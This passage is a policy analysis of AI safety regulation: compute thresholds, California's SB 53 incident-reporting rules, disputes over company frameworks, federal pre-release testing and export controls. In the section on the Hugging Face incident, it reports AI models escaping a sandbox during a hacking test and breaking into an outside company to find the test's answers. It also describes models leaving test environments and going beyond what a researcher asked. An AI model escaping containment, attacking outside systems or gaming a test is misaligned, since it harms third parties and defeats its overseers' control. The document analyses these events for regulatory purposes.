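The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, because they choose the model's size and training data in advance. The threshold can therefore trigger rules that must apply during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. Developers can't run a capability test until there is a model to test, as critics of SB 1047's first version pointed out.

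It is also easier to count operations than to measure danger. Two competent teams can test the same model for help with biological weapons and reach different conclusions because one is better at drawing out its abilities. But counting operations has ambiguities too, including how to treat reinforcement learning and numerical precision. Many chips can do 8-bit arithmetic at least twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, but the state laws count each operation equally. A company that switches to 8-bit training could therefore double its official total while running its chips for the same amount of time.

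Outsiders have much more trouble verifying compute. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained some of its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks that several of them were below 10^26. Even a careful observer had apparently overestimated these models' compute by a factor of at least three, which put them on the wrong side of the legal threshold. SB 53's transparency reports don't have to state a model's training compute, so a company can treat a model as exempt without publishing the number needed to check this. The AI Act requires companies to document their training compute and to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that they will. Capabilities are easier for outsiders to check, since anyone with access to a released model can test at least some of them.

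Another argument for a compute threshold is that it protects small developers, because large training runs are expensive. At the price implied by SB 1047's thresholds, a run of 10^25 operations costs $10 million, so a general threshold at that level could affect well-funded startups. But the revenue test in the state laws already exempts them from most duties, and Anthropic's proposal applies only to large developers.

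The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for current thresholds to work well. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses after release. Given an hour to reason, a model may solve a problem that it would get wrong in a minute, but its training compute is the same in both cases.

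Compute can still indicate who can build the strongest models. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN worried that efficient training would undermine international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods cut that by two thirds, a rival would still need 10^26 to match it. Both operation counts are guesses, and further improvements would reduce the second. A threshold that misses some dangerous models can still help find others, provided the law has another way to reach those it misses.

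Lawmakers could combine a compute test with a capability test. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists training compute alongside company valuation, investment and staff numbers, and adds a separate capability requirement. The measure would let a commission adjust the compute threshold by regulation.

Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of operations misses. But Kaplan points out that reinforcement learning doesn't affect it, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they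 can do. He argues that a complete system would have to address weaknesses like this.

A two-step rule would be closer to the researchers' original proposal. For example, large developers could test every model above 10^25 operations and take on the full duties only for those that show dangerous abilities. This would spare developers most of the paperwork for harmless models, but their duties would depend on the test results, so they would have a reason to run weak tests. SB 53 gives no state agency the power to test the models itself.

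## The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and two disputes soon tested its wording. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. It probably had no duty to report the break-in to California.

### The Hugging Face incident

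On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked part of its infrastructure. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

Five days later, OpenAI identified the attackers as its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one it had not released. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It meant to confine them to an environment with no internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to leave the environment or attack a real company. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the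 intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its test.

The day before, OpenAI had disclosed a different escape, in which an unreleased model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By November, the California governor's office was referring to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

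### Three events and four kinds of incident

A developer has to report an event to California only if it is one of the four kinds of critical safety incident. The table shows how these four kinds apply to three events, assuming that each involves a frontier model and nobody gets hurt.

| Kind of incident | Intruders steal a model's weights | A model breaks into an outside system | A model deceives its monitors during a test |
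|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights that causes death or injury | No | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No | Only if the damage exceeds $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No | No | No |
| Deception of the developer | No, the intruders are human | Possibly | Possibly |
| Must the developer report it? | No | Probably not | Only if the test was not designed to elicit the deception, and the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

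Under SB 53, whether a developer must report the theft of model weights can depend on whether anyone is hurt. If thieves used a stolen model to wreck $400 million of equipment at a port without injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft, because the damage is below $1 billion. It would have to report the theft if the attack broke one dock worker's wrist.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, applied the four categories to the Hugging Face break-in. They concluded that only the deception category could apply, and that it was uncertain whether the incident met all of its conditions. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions, but public accounts don't show whether the models tried to hide this. The test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company,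 so the exception for tests may not apply.

Arnold and Llerena consider the catastrophic risk condition the hardest to meet. The incident injured nobody and did little financial damage, far short of mass casualties. They add that most improvements in a model's abilities also increase the harm it could do.

The attorney general could reasonably argue that the incident was reportable. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's models had just done both. The harm was too small to meet that definition, but the deception category doesn't require any harm to have occurred. Still, the state seems to have read the law more narrowly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting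 threshold.

SB 53's exception covers only deception that a test was designed to elicit, and it does not apply to the three categories that require actual harm. KQED's explanation that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is therefore too broad.

An earlier Anthropic test shows how hard the exception can be to apply. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went beyond the request and found a way to reach the wider internet. If it had deceived Anthropic's monitors throughout, the exception would probably have covered the escape, because the researcher had asked for it. The extra steps would have been harder to classify, and Anthropic would have had to decide whether they showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

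A company may need a long investigation to answer that question, or even to establish that a model was being deceptive. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce this information, so the duty to report shouldn't depend on already having it.

### Whether the compute threshold excluded the incident

Sam McCandlish's explanation, which IT之家 reported, was that the compute threshold had left the incident outside regulation.

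This is possible. If OpenAI trained both models with less than 10^26 operations, the Act did not require a report, however serious the harm. But AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, and McCandlish doesn't know OpenAI's figures. The state's statement doesn't settle the matter either, because "reporting threshold" could refer to the amount of compute or to the severity of the incident.

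Even if McCandlish is right about the compute, the definition of an incident was probably a second obstacle to reporting. Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25 would bring more models under the Act, but a similar attack by one of them would still fall outside the three harm categories, and it is doubtful that the fourth would cover it. A wider definition of an incident would not cover a model below the compute threshold. To be sure of receiving a report, California would have to change both the threshold and the definition.

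### Harm and near misses

In the Hugging Face incident, the models broke into a real company and took data, but SB 53 treats it much like a near miss because nobody was injured. California already requires companies to disclose some breaches of customer data, so a company hacked by an AI model might have to disclose the attack while the model's developer does not.

Legislators chose this approach in 2025, when they limited several kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", in the words of a California Legislature analysis. New York and Illinois copied the definition, although New York's original bill would have come closer to covering the incident.

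The main argument for reporting near misses is that a government would hear about disasters anyway, so it learns little from reports of them. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report stolen models and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or show that a safety measure failed.

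These extra criteria are also hard to apply, because engineers see models do unexpected things every day and a company can't easily tell which ones state officials would want to know about. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency define the details and revise them as officials learn more, but SB 53 doesn't give California's agencies that power.

To avoid punishing companies that test carefully, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting them combine and anonymise less urgent cases in periodic reports. After a serious event, a company could send a short notice first and the details once it has dealt with the problem. They would also set minimum standards for risk assessments, so a company couldn't avoid reporting by testing less.

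California could make a smaller change with fewer of these problems by writing a rule that names two events: someone taking a model's weights, and a model entering a system without permission. Engineers can usually establish from records whether either event happened. The rule would not require anyone to judge a model's intentions or estimate the future risk of catastrophe.

Requiring more reports would still not ensure that they were useful. Arnold and Llerena note that existing state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. For the Hugging Face incident, they want to know how secure the test environment was, whether the instructions had pushed the models towards cheating, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI voluntarily published a summary and said it had contacted law enforcement, but a company that disclosed nothing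 would have attracted less scrutiny.

The first official public account of what companies have reported will come from the Office of Emergency Services. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the models were safe or that most of the "dozens" of escapes fell outside the statute's definition of such an incident.

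### An ambiguous phrase in OpenAI's framework

The dispute over OpenAI's framework began with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in early February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the release as the first that the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, and applied the rating as a precaution. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will not release a model rated High until safeguards are in place, as Fortune (2026) reported at the launch.

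The Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had left out some of these safeguards. The framework includes protections against misaligned models, meaning ones that deceive their developers, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The group interpreted the framework as requiring these protections on the basis of the high cybersecurity rating alone.

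OpenAI replied that this interpretation was wrong. According to Fortune (2026), the company said it needs the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. But it also called the framework's disputed wording, "in conjunction with", "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report.

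Suppose a model is excellent at finding security flaws but loses track of its work after an hour. Under the Midas Project's interpretation, the company must install the misalignment safeguards before releasing it, but under OpenAI's, the company can release it without them.

Before 2026, OpenAI could have settled the argument over the phrase by explaining what it meant, because the framework was voluntary and courts would not enforce it. Under SB 53, a judge would have to interpret the phrase if the attorney general brought a case, and that interpretation could determine whether OpenAI was fined up to $1 million.

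It is hard to predict which side would win, because a framework has features of both a contract and a statute but is neither. Courts sometimes interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project, but they are often reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI.

OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defence. The Act's good-faith exemption protects statements about risk and compliance, so it could cover the system card's claim that OpenAI was "activating the associated safeguards" if someone argued that the claim was misleading. It doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework.

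The company could also argue that the duty applies only to models that actually reach the high level, and that it had rated its own model high only as a precaution. If a court accepted this argument, a company could claim credit for a cautious rating while choosing which safeguards to apply, but rejecting it would give companies a reason not to rate uncertain models cautiously.

OpenAI tried to clarify its framework's wording in a safety report. If the clarification only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI did not need to do anything more. But if it removed a safeguard that the original wording required, OpenAI arguably should have amended the framework and published its reasons.

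The Midas Project can publicise an alleged violation, but only the attorney general can seek a penalty under the Act. The group also has no right to see the internal records that would show which safeguards OpenAI had running on the day of release. An auditor like those Illinois will require from 2028 could ask for those records.

### Weaker promises to pause

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote in their first policies that they would stop work on a model that proved too dangerous.

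The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices twice a year, found that by July 2026 both companies, as well as Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development as their models approached certain danger levels, KQED reports. The institute also found that all four were publicly suggesting they were open to pausing.

SB 53 may have contributed, since a company that breaks a promise to pause now risks a fine. But the timing alone doesn't show that the law was the reason, because Stelling and colleagues had found unexplained weakening in company policies before SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points to commercial pressure as a reason companies set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Such pressure could explain the weakening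 both before and after the law took effect.

Companies must now publish a justification when they change their frameworks. This should make their stated reasons easier to find, but it will be less useful for judging the law's effect. A company that removed a promise in order to avoid a fine could also have had other reasons, such as competition or better testing methods. It could truthfully cite those and would have little incentive to mention the fine.

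### The Carnegie Endowment's advice

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws. In it, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the Act as a way to gather evidence when policymakers could entrench bad rules by acting early or leave the public unprotected by waiting.

They identify several early choices that could shape the system for years, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They also want California to build more capacity for outside evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

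The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports the concern that frameworks lack detail, since a more precise framework would have left less to argue about. But California can't fully solve this problem when it implements SB 53, because the law doesn't let an agency set a binding standard for how specific a framework must be. Officials can publish guidance and the attorney general can challenge weak documents, but anything stronger would need new legislation.

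Several contributors to the report have since moved to organisations that its advice affects. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's 2025 working group, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the report's advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The report discloses these moves and lists the contributors' work as completed before them. The moves still show how few people have the expertise to advise on these laws, comply with them and administer them.

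### Executive Order N-9-26 and the November recommendations

California Governor Newsom responded to the summer's incidents on 18 September 2026 with *Executive Order N-9-26*, which cites AI agents that had hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months", and people who had apparently tried to use AI products to create biological weapons.

The order speeds up two new laws on outside checks, SB 813 and AB 1405. The Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for approving independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027, and has until December to set up the registry of AI auditors. A governor can't rewrite SB 53 by executive order, so Newsom asked the agency to study four possible changes to state law:

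- placing verification organisations inside large developers' labs to carry out regular audits and evaluations;
- having outsiders verify companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and regular checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

The kill switch resembles the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) described the order as reviving parts of that bill. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong, but by September, according to Pho, he was arguing that Newsom should have approved SB 1047.

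The order specifies that the new definition should cover the incidents that large developers had recently reported. It doesn't mention the compute threshold, so it treats the definition of an incident as the main gap. However, "loss of control" usually means that a model has escaped its developer's control, not that someone has stolen its weights. A definition based only on that phrase could cover the Hugging Face incident but still exclude the theft of weights when nobody is hurt.

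The agency's recommendations, published on 18 November, go further than the order. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (LAist, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

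A shutdown power is useful only if someone notices the problem in time. During the Hugging Face attack, the victim stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible, so neither OpenAI nor the state would have known which model to shut down. Better monitoring and a more secure test environment would probably have helped more. The recommendations partly address this by requiring verified plans for containing a model as well as switching it off. As with SB 1047, a developer could not shut down other people's copies of a model it had published.

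Newsom had asked the agency to judge whether the changes were technically feasible. The agency's outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study and Rob Reich of Stanford, who mainly study how to govern technology, and Jason Goldman, a former product leader at Google and Twitter. By contrast, computer scientists helped write the 2025 working group's report. Engineers who run frontier models could therefore still contribute much to questions such as how quickly a company can shut down a model running in many data centres.

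The recommendations do not bind companies until legislators act on them. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January 2027. If legislators passed a wider definition of an incident in 2027, it would normally apply from 2028. Two thirds of legislators could bring it into force sooner by passing it as an urgency measure, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a LessWrong post.

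## Federal pre-release testing in the United States

California would need a new law to require independent tests of AI models. The federal government has tested some models before release since 2024 without such a law, because the companies agreed to the tests. In June 2026, the government showed that it could also take a model off the market, which gave companies a much stronger reason to keep agreeing.

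In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, access to their major new models before and after release. A year earlier, the companies had promised the White House that independent experts would help look for weaknesses in their models. The institute could now do some of that work, but it had no power to block a release. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed agreements too.

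The government became more concerned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced, and restricted access to, Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which such models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". The order President Trump signed on 2 June did not include that requirement.

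### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to do two things. They had to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer:

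- ask the government whether its model is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has a say in the design of the benchmark and the framework, but the director does not have to consult it about the threshold.

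The order's 30-day period ends when the company releases the model to its trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. If a company plans to release a model to its partners on 31 March, the government can have it from 1 March. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may then have the model to themselves. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

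The American state laws define a frontier model by training compute, whereas the order defines a covered model by what it can do. The order's approach is closer to what researchers recommended, and it could include an efficiently trained model that falls outside the state laws. But the benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement.

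The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for releasing a model. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute, and that courts would have stopped any attempt. The White House wrote in a social media post, quoted by PBS, that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary process but worried that the order is vague about which models qualify.

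### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June, while officials were still writing the framework, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Export-control law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers to make sure it complied. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a nonprofit filed in a later lawsuit over the government's secrecy.

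Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that the company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Reuters obtained the Commerce Department's letter and reported that it cited the danger that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026).

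Both accounts could be true, since a foreign intelligence service would want to get around the safeguards, but it is still unclear what Anthropic would have had to fix. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published its order. If the government objected to the bypass, it was judging the model with its safeguards in place, and better safeguards might have satisfied it. If it objected to the model's underlying ability, no amount of refusal training would have been enough. OpenAI's 2023 policy treated these as separate questions by grading each model before and after mitigation.

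The government first let a limited set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it ended the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June but instead released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

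A limited release alone is not a sign of government pressure, since Anthropic had restricted Mythos in April. Altman's statement is better evidence because it shows that OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request, though it doesn't show what would have happened if the company had refused.

### Whether the system amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks these events amount to a licensing system. In an article for the center, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he writes that no single step created a licence, but that after the action against Anthropic, every other developer had to treat a government request as an implicit threat. His later analysis for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), lists what the public still doesn't know about the framework, including which models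 it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer who had predicted "involuntary licensing" when Trump signed the order judged that the prediction had come true by 26 June.

Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Defense Department for months, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration may have been punishing a critic when it acted against the company. If so, a company on better terms with the White House had less to fear, and the threat Conner describes was weaker. Still, OpenAI gave up its planned launch two weeks later, so at least one other company thought it wise to cooperate.

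Conner accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to a president imposing such restrictions alone under unpublished rules. In his example, officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. A licensing law would normally set criteria and let rejected applicants appeal. The June order does neither, and a company that "voluntarily" delays a release has no formal decision to challenge in court.

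### What is public about the framework

The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web, and officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed on those meetings. The table combines these accounts with the text of the order.

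| Question | What is known | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | The order refers to advanced hacking ability; the framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state of the art" and pose a national security risk | The threshold, and what either phrase means |
| What do officials test? | The benchmark measures hacking ability | The tests, whether safeguards are on or off, and whether officials also test for other dangers |
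| What counts as passing? | Nothing | Whether a pass mark exists |
| What follows a bad result? | The order authorises no ban | What officials may ask for, and for how long |
| Who gets early access? | Companies and the government choose partners together | Their names and the criteria |

The third row shows the most important gap. The benchmark's threshold determines whether a model should be reviewed, not whether it is safe to release. A company policy with an if-then commitment at least names safeguards that must be ready once a model crosses the threshold, but the order names none.

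Suppose a company builds a closed model that is very good at finding flaws in banking software. The company asks the government whether the model is covered, is told that it is, and hands it over for 30 days. Officials then ask the company to limit the model to twenty partners for another two months. The company may refuse, because the order gives officials no power to insist. But it can't look up which test result would have satisfied them, and it has to guess whether the Commerce Department would respond to a refusal with a letter like the one Anthropic received.

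Under one reported rule, which goes further than the state laws, the model stays in a high-security environment during the 30 days, the company logs everyone who uses it, and employees have only limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean that a company might have to restrict its own staff's use of the model. SB 53 only requires companies to describe how they manage internal use. But officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, which engineers may already have been using for months.

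The framework reportedly excludes open models. This spares their developers a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Nolan also points out that the framework exempts the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. Officials told companies that they were considering extending it to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret, because companies that knew the questions could train their models to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments would learn which hacking abilities the NSA considers most valuable. The argument for keeping the procedure secret is weaker, since officials could publish how long a review takes, what kinds of danger they test for and what a company can do after a bad result without revealing any test questions. Americans for Responsible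 Innovation, a policy group that wants stricter rules, said in a post Nolan quoted that a rulebook doesn't work "if only tech companies know what's in" it.

### The refusal to release the text

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies for the framework, its legal basis and the names of the companies involved. It sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that the order classifies only the benchmarking, and that officials had already shown the framework to selected companies. When Axios asked in August why the framework was secret, a White House official acknowledged it was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

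The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government is withholding it partly under the exemption for classified information, claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the document later or the official was mistaken.

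The index lists 28 messages to AI companies that name trusted partners approved for early access to a covered model. The first is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release and five weeks before the date on the framework. The government was therefore approving partners before it had finished the rules for approving them. It pointed to a May draft of the executive order for the framework's legal authority, but withheld that draft too. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether these exemptions apply.

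Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the companies that reviewed the draft changed its definitions. The NSA and the three companies employ many of the people best qualified to define a dangerous hacking ability, so the definitions could be excellent, but they could also favour those companies.

### Who should have written a standard

In June 2026 Joshua Achiam and Adrien Ecoffet, two researchers known for their work at OpenAI, disagreed about why the government had no ready-made standard. Achiam blamed the AI safety community for not having produced one, while Ecoffet pointed to indifference or opposition from others.

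Achiam's criticism is fair where it concerns a pass mark. Company thresholds use phrases such as "significantly help", which competent testers can interpret differently, and the field lacks settled methods of measurement, as Cotra argued about audits. An official drafting an order in June would not have found a numerical pass mark that most researchers accepted.

But researchers had already proposed many measures that a government could adopt. The EU's Code of Practice, written by independent experts, has detailed rules for testing and reporting. California's legislators added outside audits to SB 53 and then removed them. The Trump administration spent 2025 opposing state rules on AI development. These cases support Ecoffet, because the proposals existed and people with power rejected or ignored them.

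Ecoffet's explanation also fits the action against Anthropic better. Anthropic complained that it had received no detailed evidence and had no proper process for responding. Even without advances in the science of testing, the government could have given the company written reasons, a deadline for repairs and a way to appeal.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic responded to the June directive by calling for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute (*Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5*, 2026). In October the company was circulating a confidential bill in Congress, and Politico published the bill on 16 October. The Next Web described the bill and the reaction to it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

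Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Had this rule been in force in June, the Commerce Department would have had to present its evidence to a judge, and Anthropic could have responded. Anthropic's position had also changed since 2024, when it opposed a provision of SB 1047 that would have let California's attorney general seek a court order before any harm occurred.

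The word "imminent" could make the power hard to use. If a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the attack might come a year after release, following months of laboratory work. A judge could find the danger catastrophic but not imminent. The alleged bypass of Fable 5's safeguards might not have met the standard either, especially if it was as narrow as Anthropic said. A lower standard would let the government act earlier, but would also make it easier to obstruct a company for political reasons, which Conner fears.

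The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. This would avoid a shortage of evaluators, but a company could choose a weak or friendly one, as it can for the yearly audit required by the Illinois law.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill before Congress. For oversight, they favored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put it in a civilian-led federal framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan told Fortune that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

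The discussion draft, which members of both parties released in June 2026, would also temporarily override certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The federal government had been trying to do this for more than a year. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. That December, an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones.

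The case for a federal override of state laws is that developers would have one set of rules instead of several. The case is strongest if the federal rules are at least as demanding as the ones they replace. New York and California differ mainly in their deadlines, so a single federal deadline would reduce public protection only a little. Replacing the Illinois audit with an evaluation by anyone the company chooses would reduce it more.

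After the criticism, Anthropic said the wording of its override of state rules was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Depending on the new wording, the override might displace only state duties that the federal law duplicates, or it could displace every state rule about frontier models, including the Illinois audit requirement, before the first auditor had reported.

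## Export controls on hacking tools and rules for open-source software

The Commerce Department had trouble with export controls on software a decade before it used them against Anthropic's models. In 2015 it drafted a rule on hacking tools that could have required security researchers to get a licence for much of their ordinary work, and a workable version did not take effect until 2022. The European Union had a similar dispute with open-source developers. Both groups complained that officials had written a definition without consulting them properly, and officials later revised both texts. The revisions show what the researchers and developers gained, although other pressures also shaped the result.

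### What counted as intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 in 2013) that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, need an export licence. Every member must agree to a change, and each then writes the controls into its own law.

During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments had spied on dissidents with software from Western companies. In response, Britain and France negotiated new controls in 2013, according to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018). At a congressional hearing in January 2016, Commerce Department official Kevin Wolf said the controls were aimed at products from Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma in Germany and Vupen in France (House of Representatives, *Wassenaar*, 2016).

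The definition of "intrusion software" has two parts. First, the software must be designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective measures, such as a sandbox, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the computer. Second, it must extract data, change data, or alter a program's normal course so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and a few other products.

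The Arrangement controlled the products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology", or know-how, for developing it. It did not control intrusion software itself because, Wolf explained, anyone might have malware on their phone without knowing it, and the negotiators did not want to make them liable.

Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a web browser. To prove the flaw is serious, she writes a short program that escapes the browser's sandbox and opens the calculator. The program is intrusion software, even though it harms nobody, because it defeats a protective measure and makes the computer follow her instructions. Under the 2013 text, she could send the program abroad, but her explanation of how to build it could count as controlled technology. She might have needed a licence to email that explanation to the browser's engineers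 in Germany, who had to understand the attack to fix the flaw.

Four computer scientists raised this problem in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014), before the United States had drafted its rule. They argued that the definition confused a technique with one of its uses. Antivirus programs, remote-management software and operating systems all alter the normal course of other programs. The paper's examples included Detours, a Microsoft library that engineers use to patch and monitor software while it runs, and BlackIce, an early personal firewall that installed itself by changing how Windows ran.

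The Detours example is debatable, because the first part of the definition also requires that the software be designed to evade monitoring or defeat protections, and Detours is a general-purpose library. The argument is stronger for tools that test defences, which must get past those defences to be useful.

### The American draft of 2015

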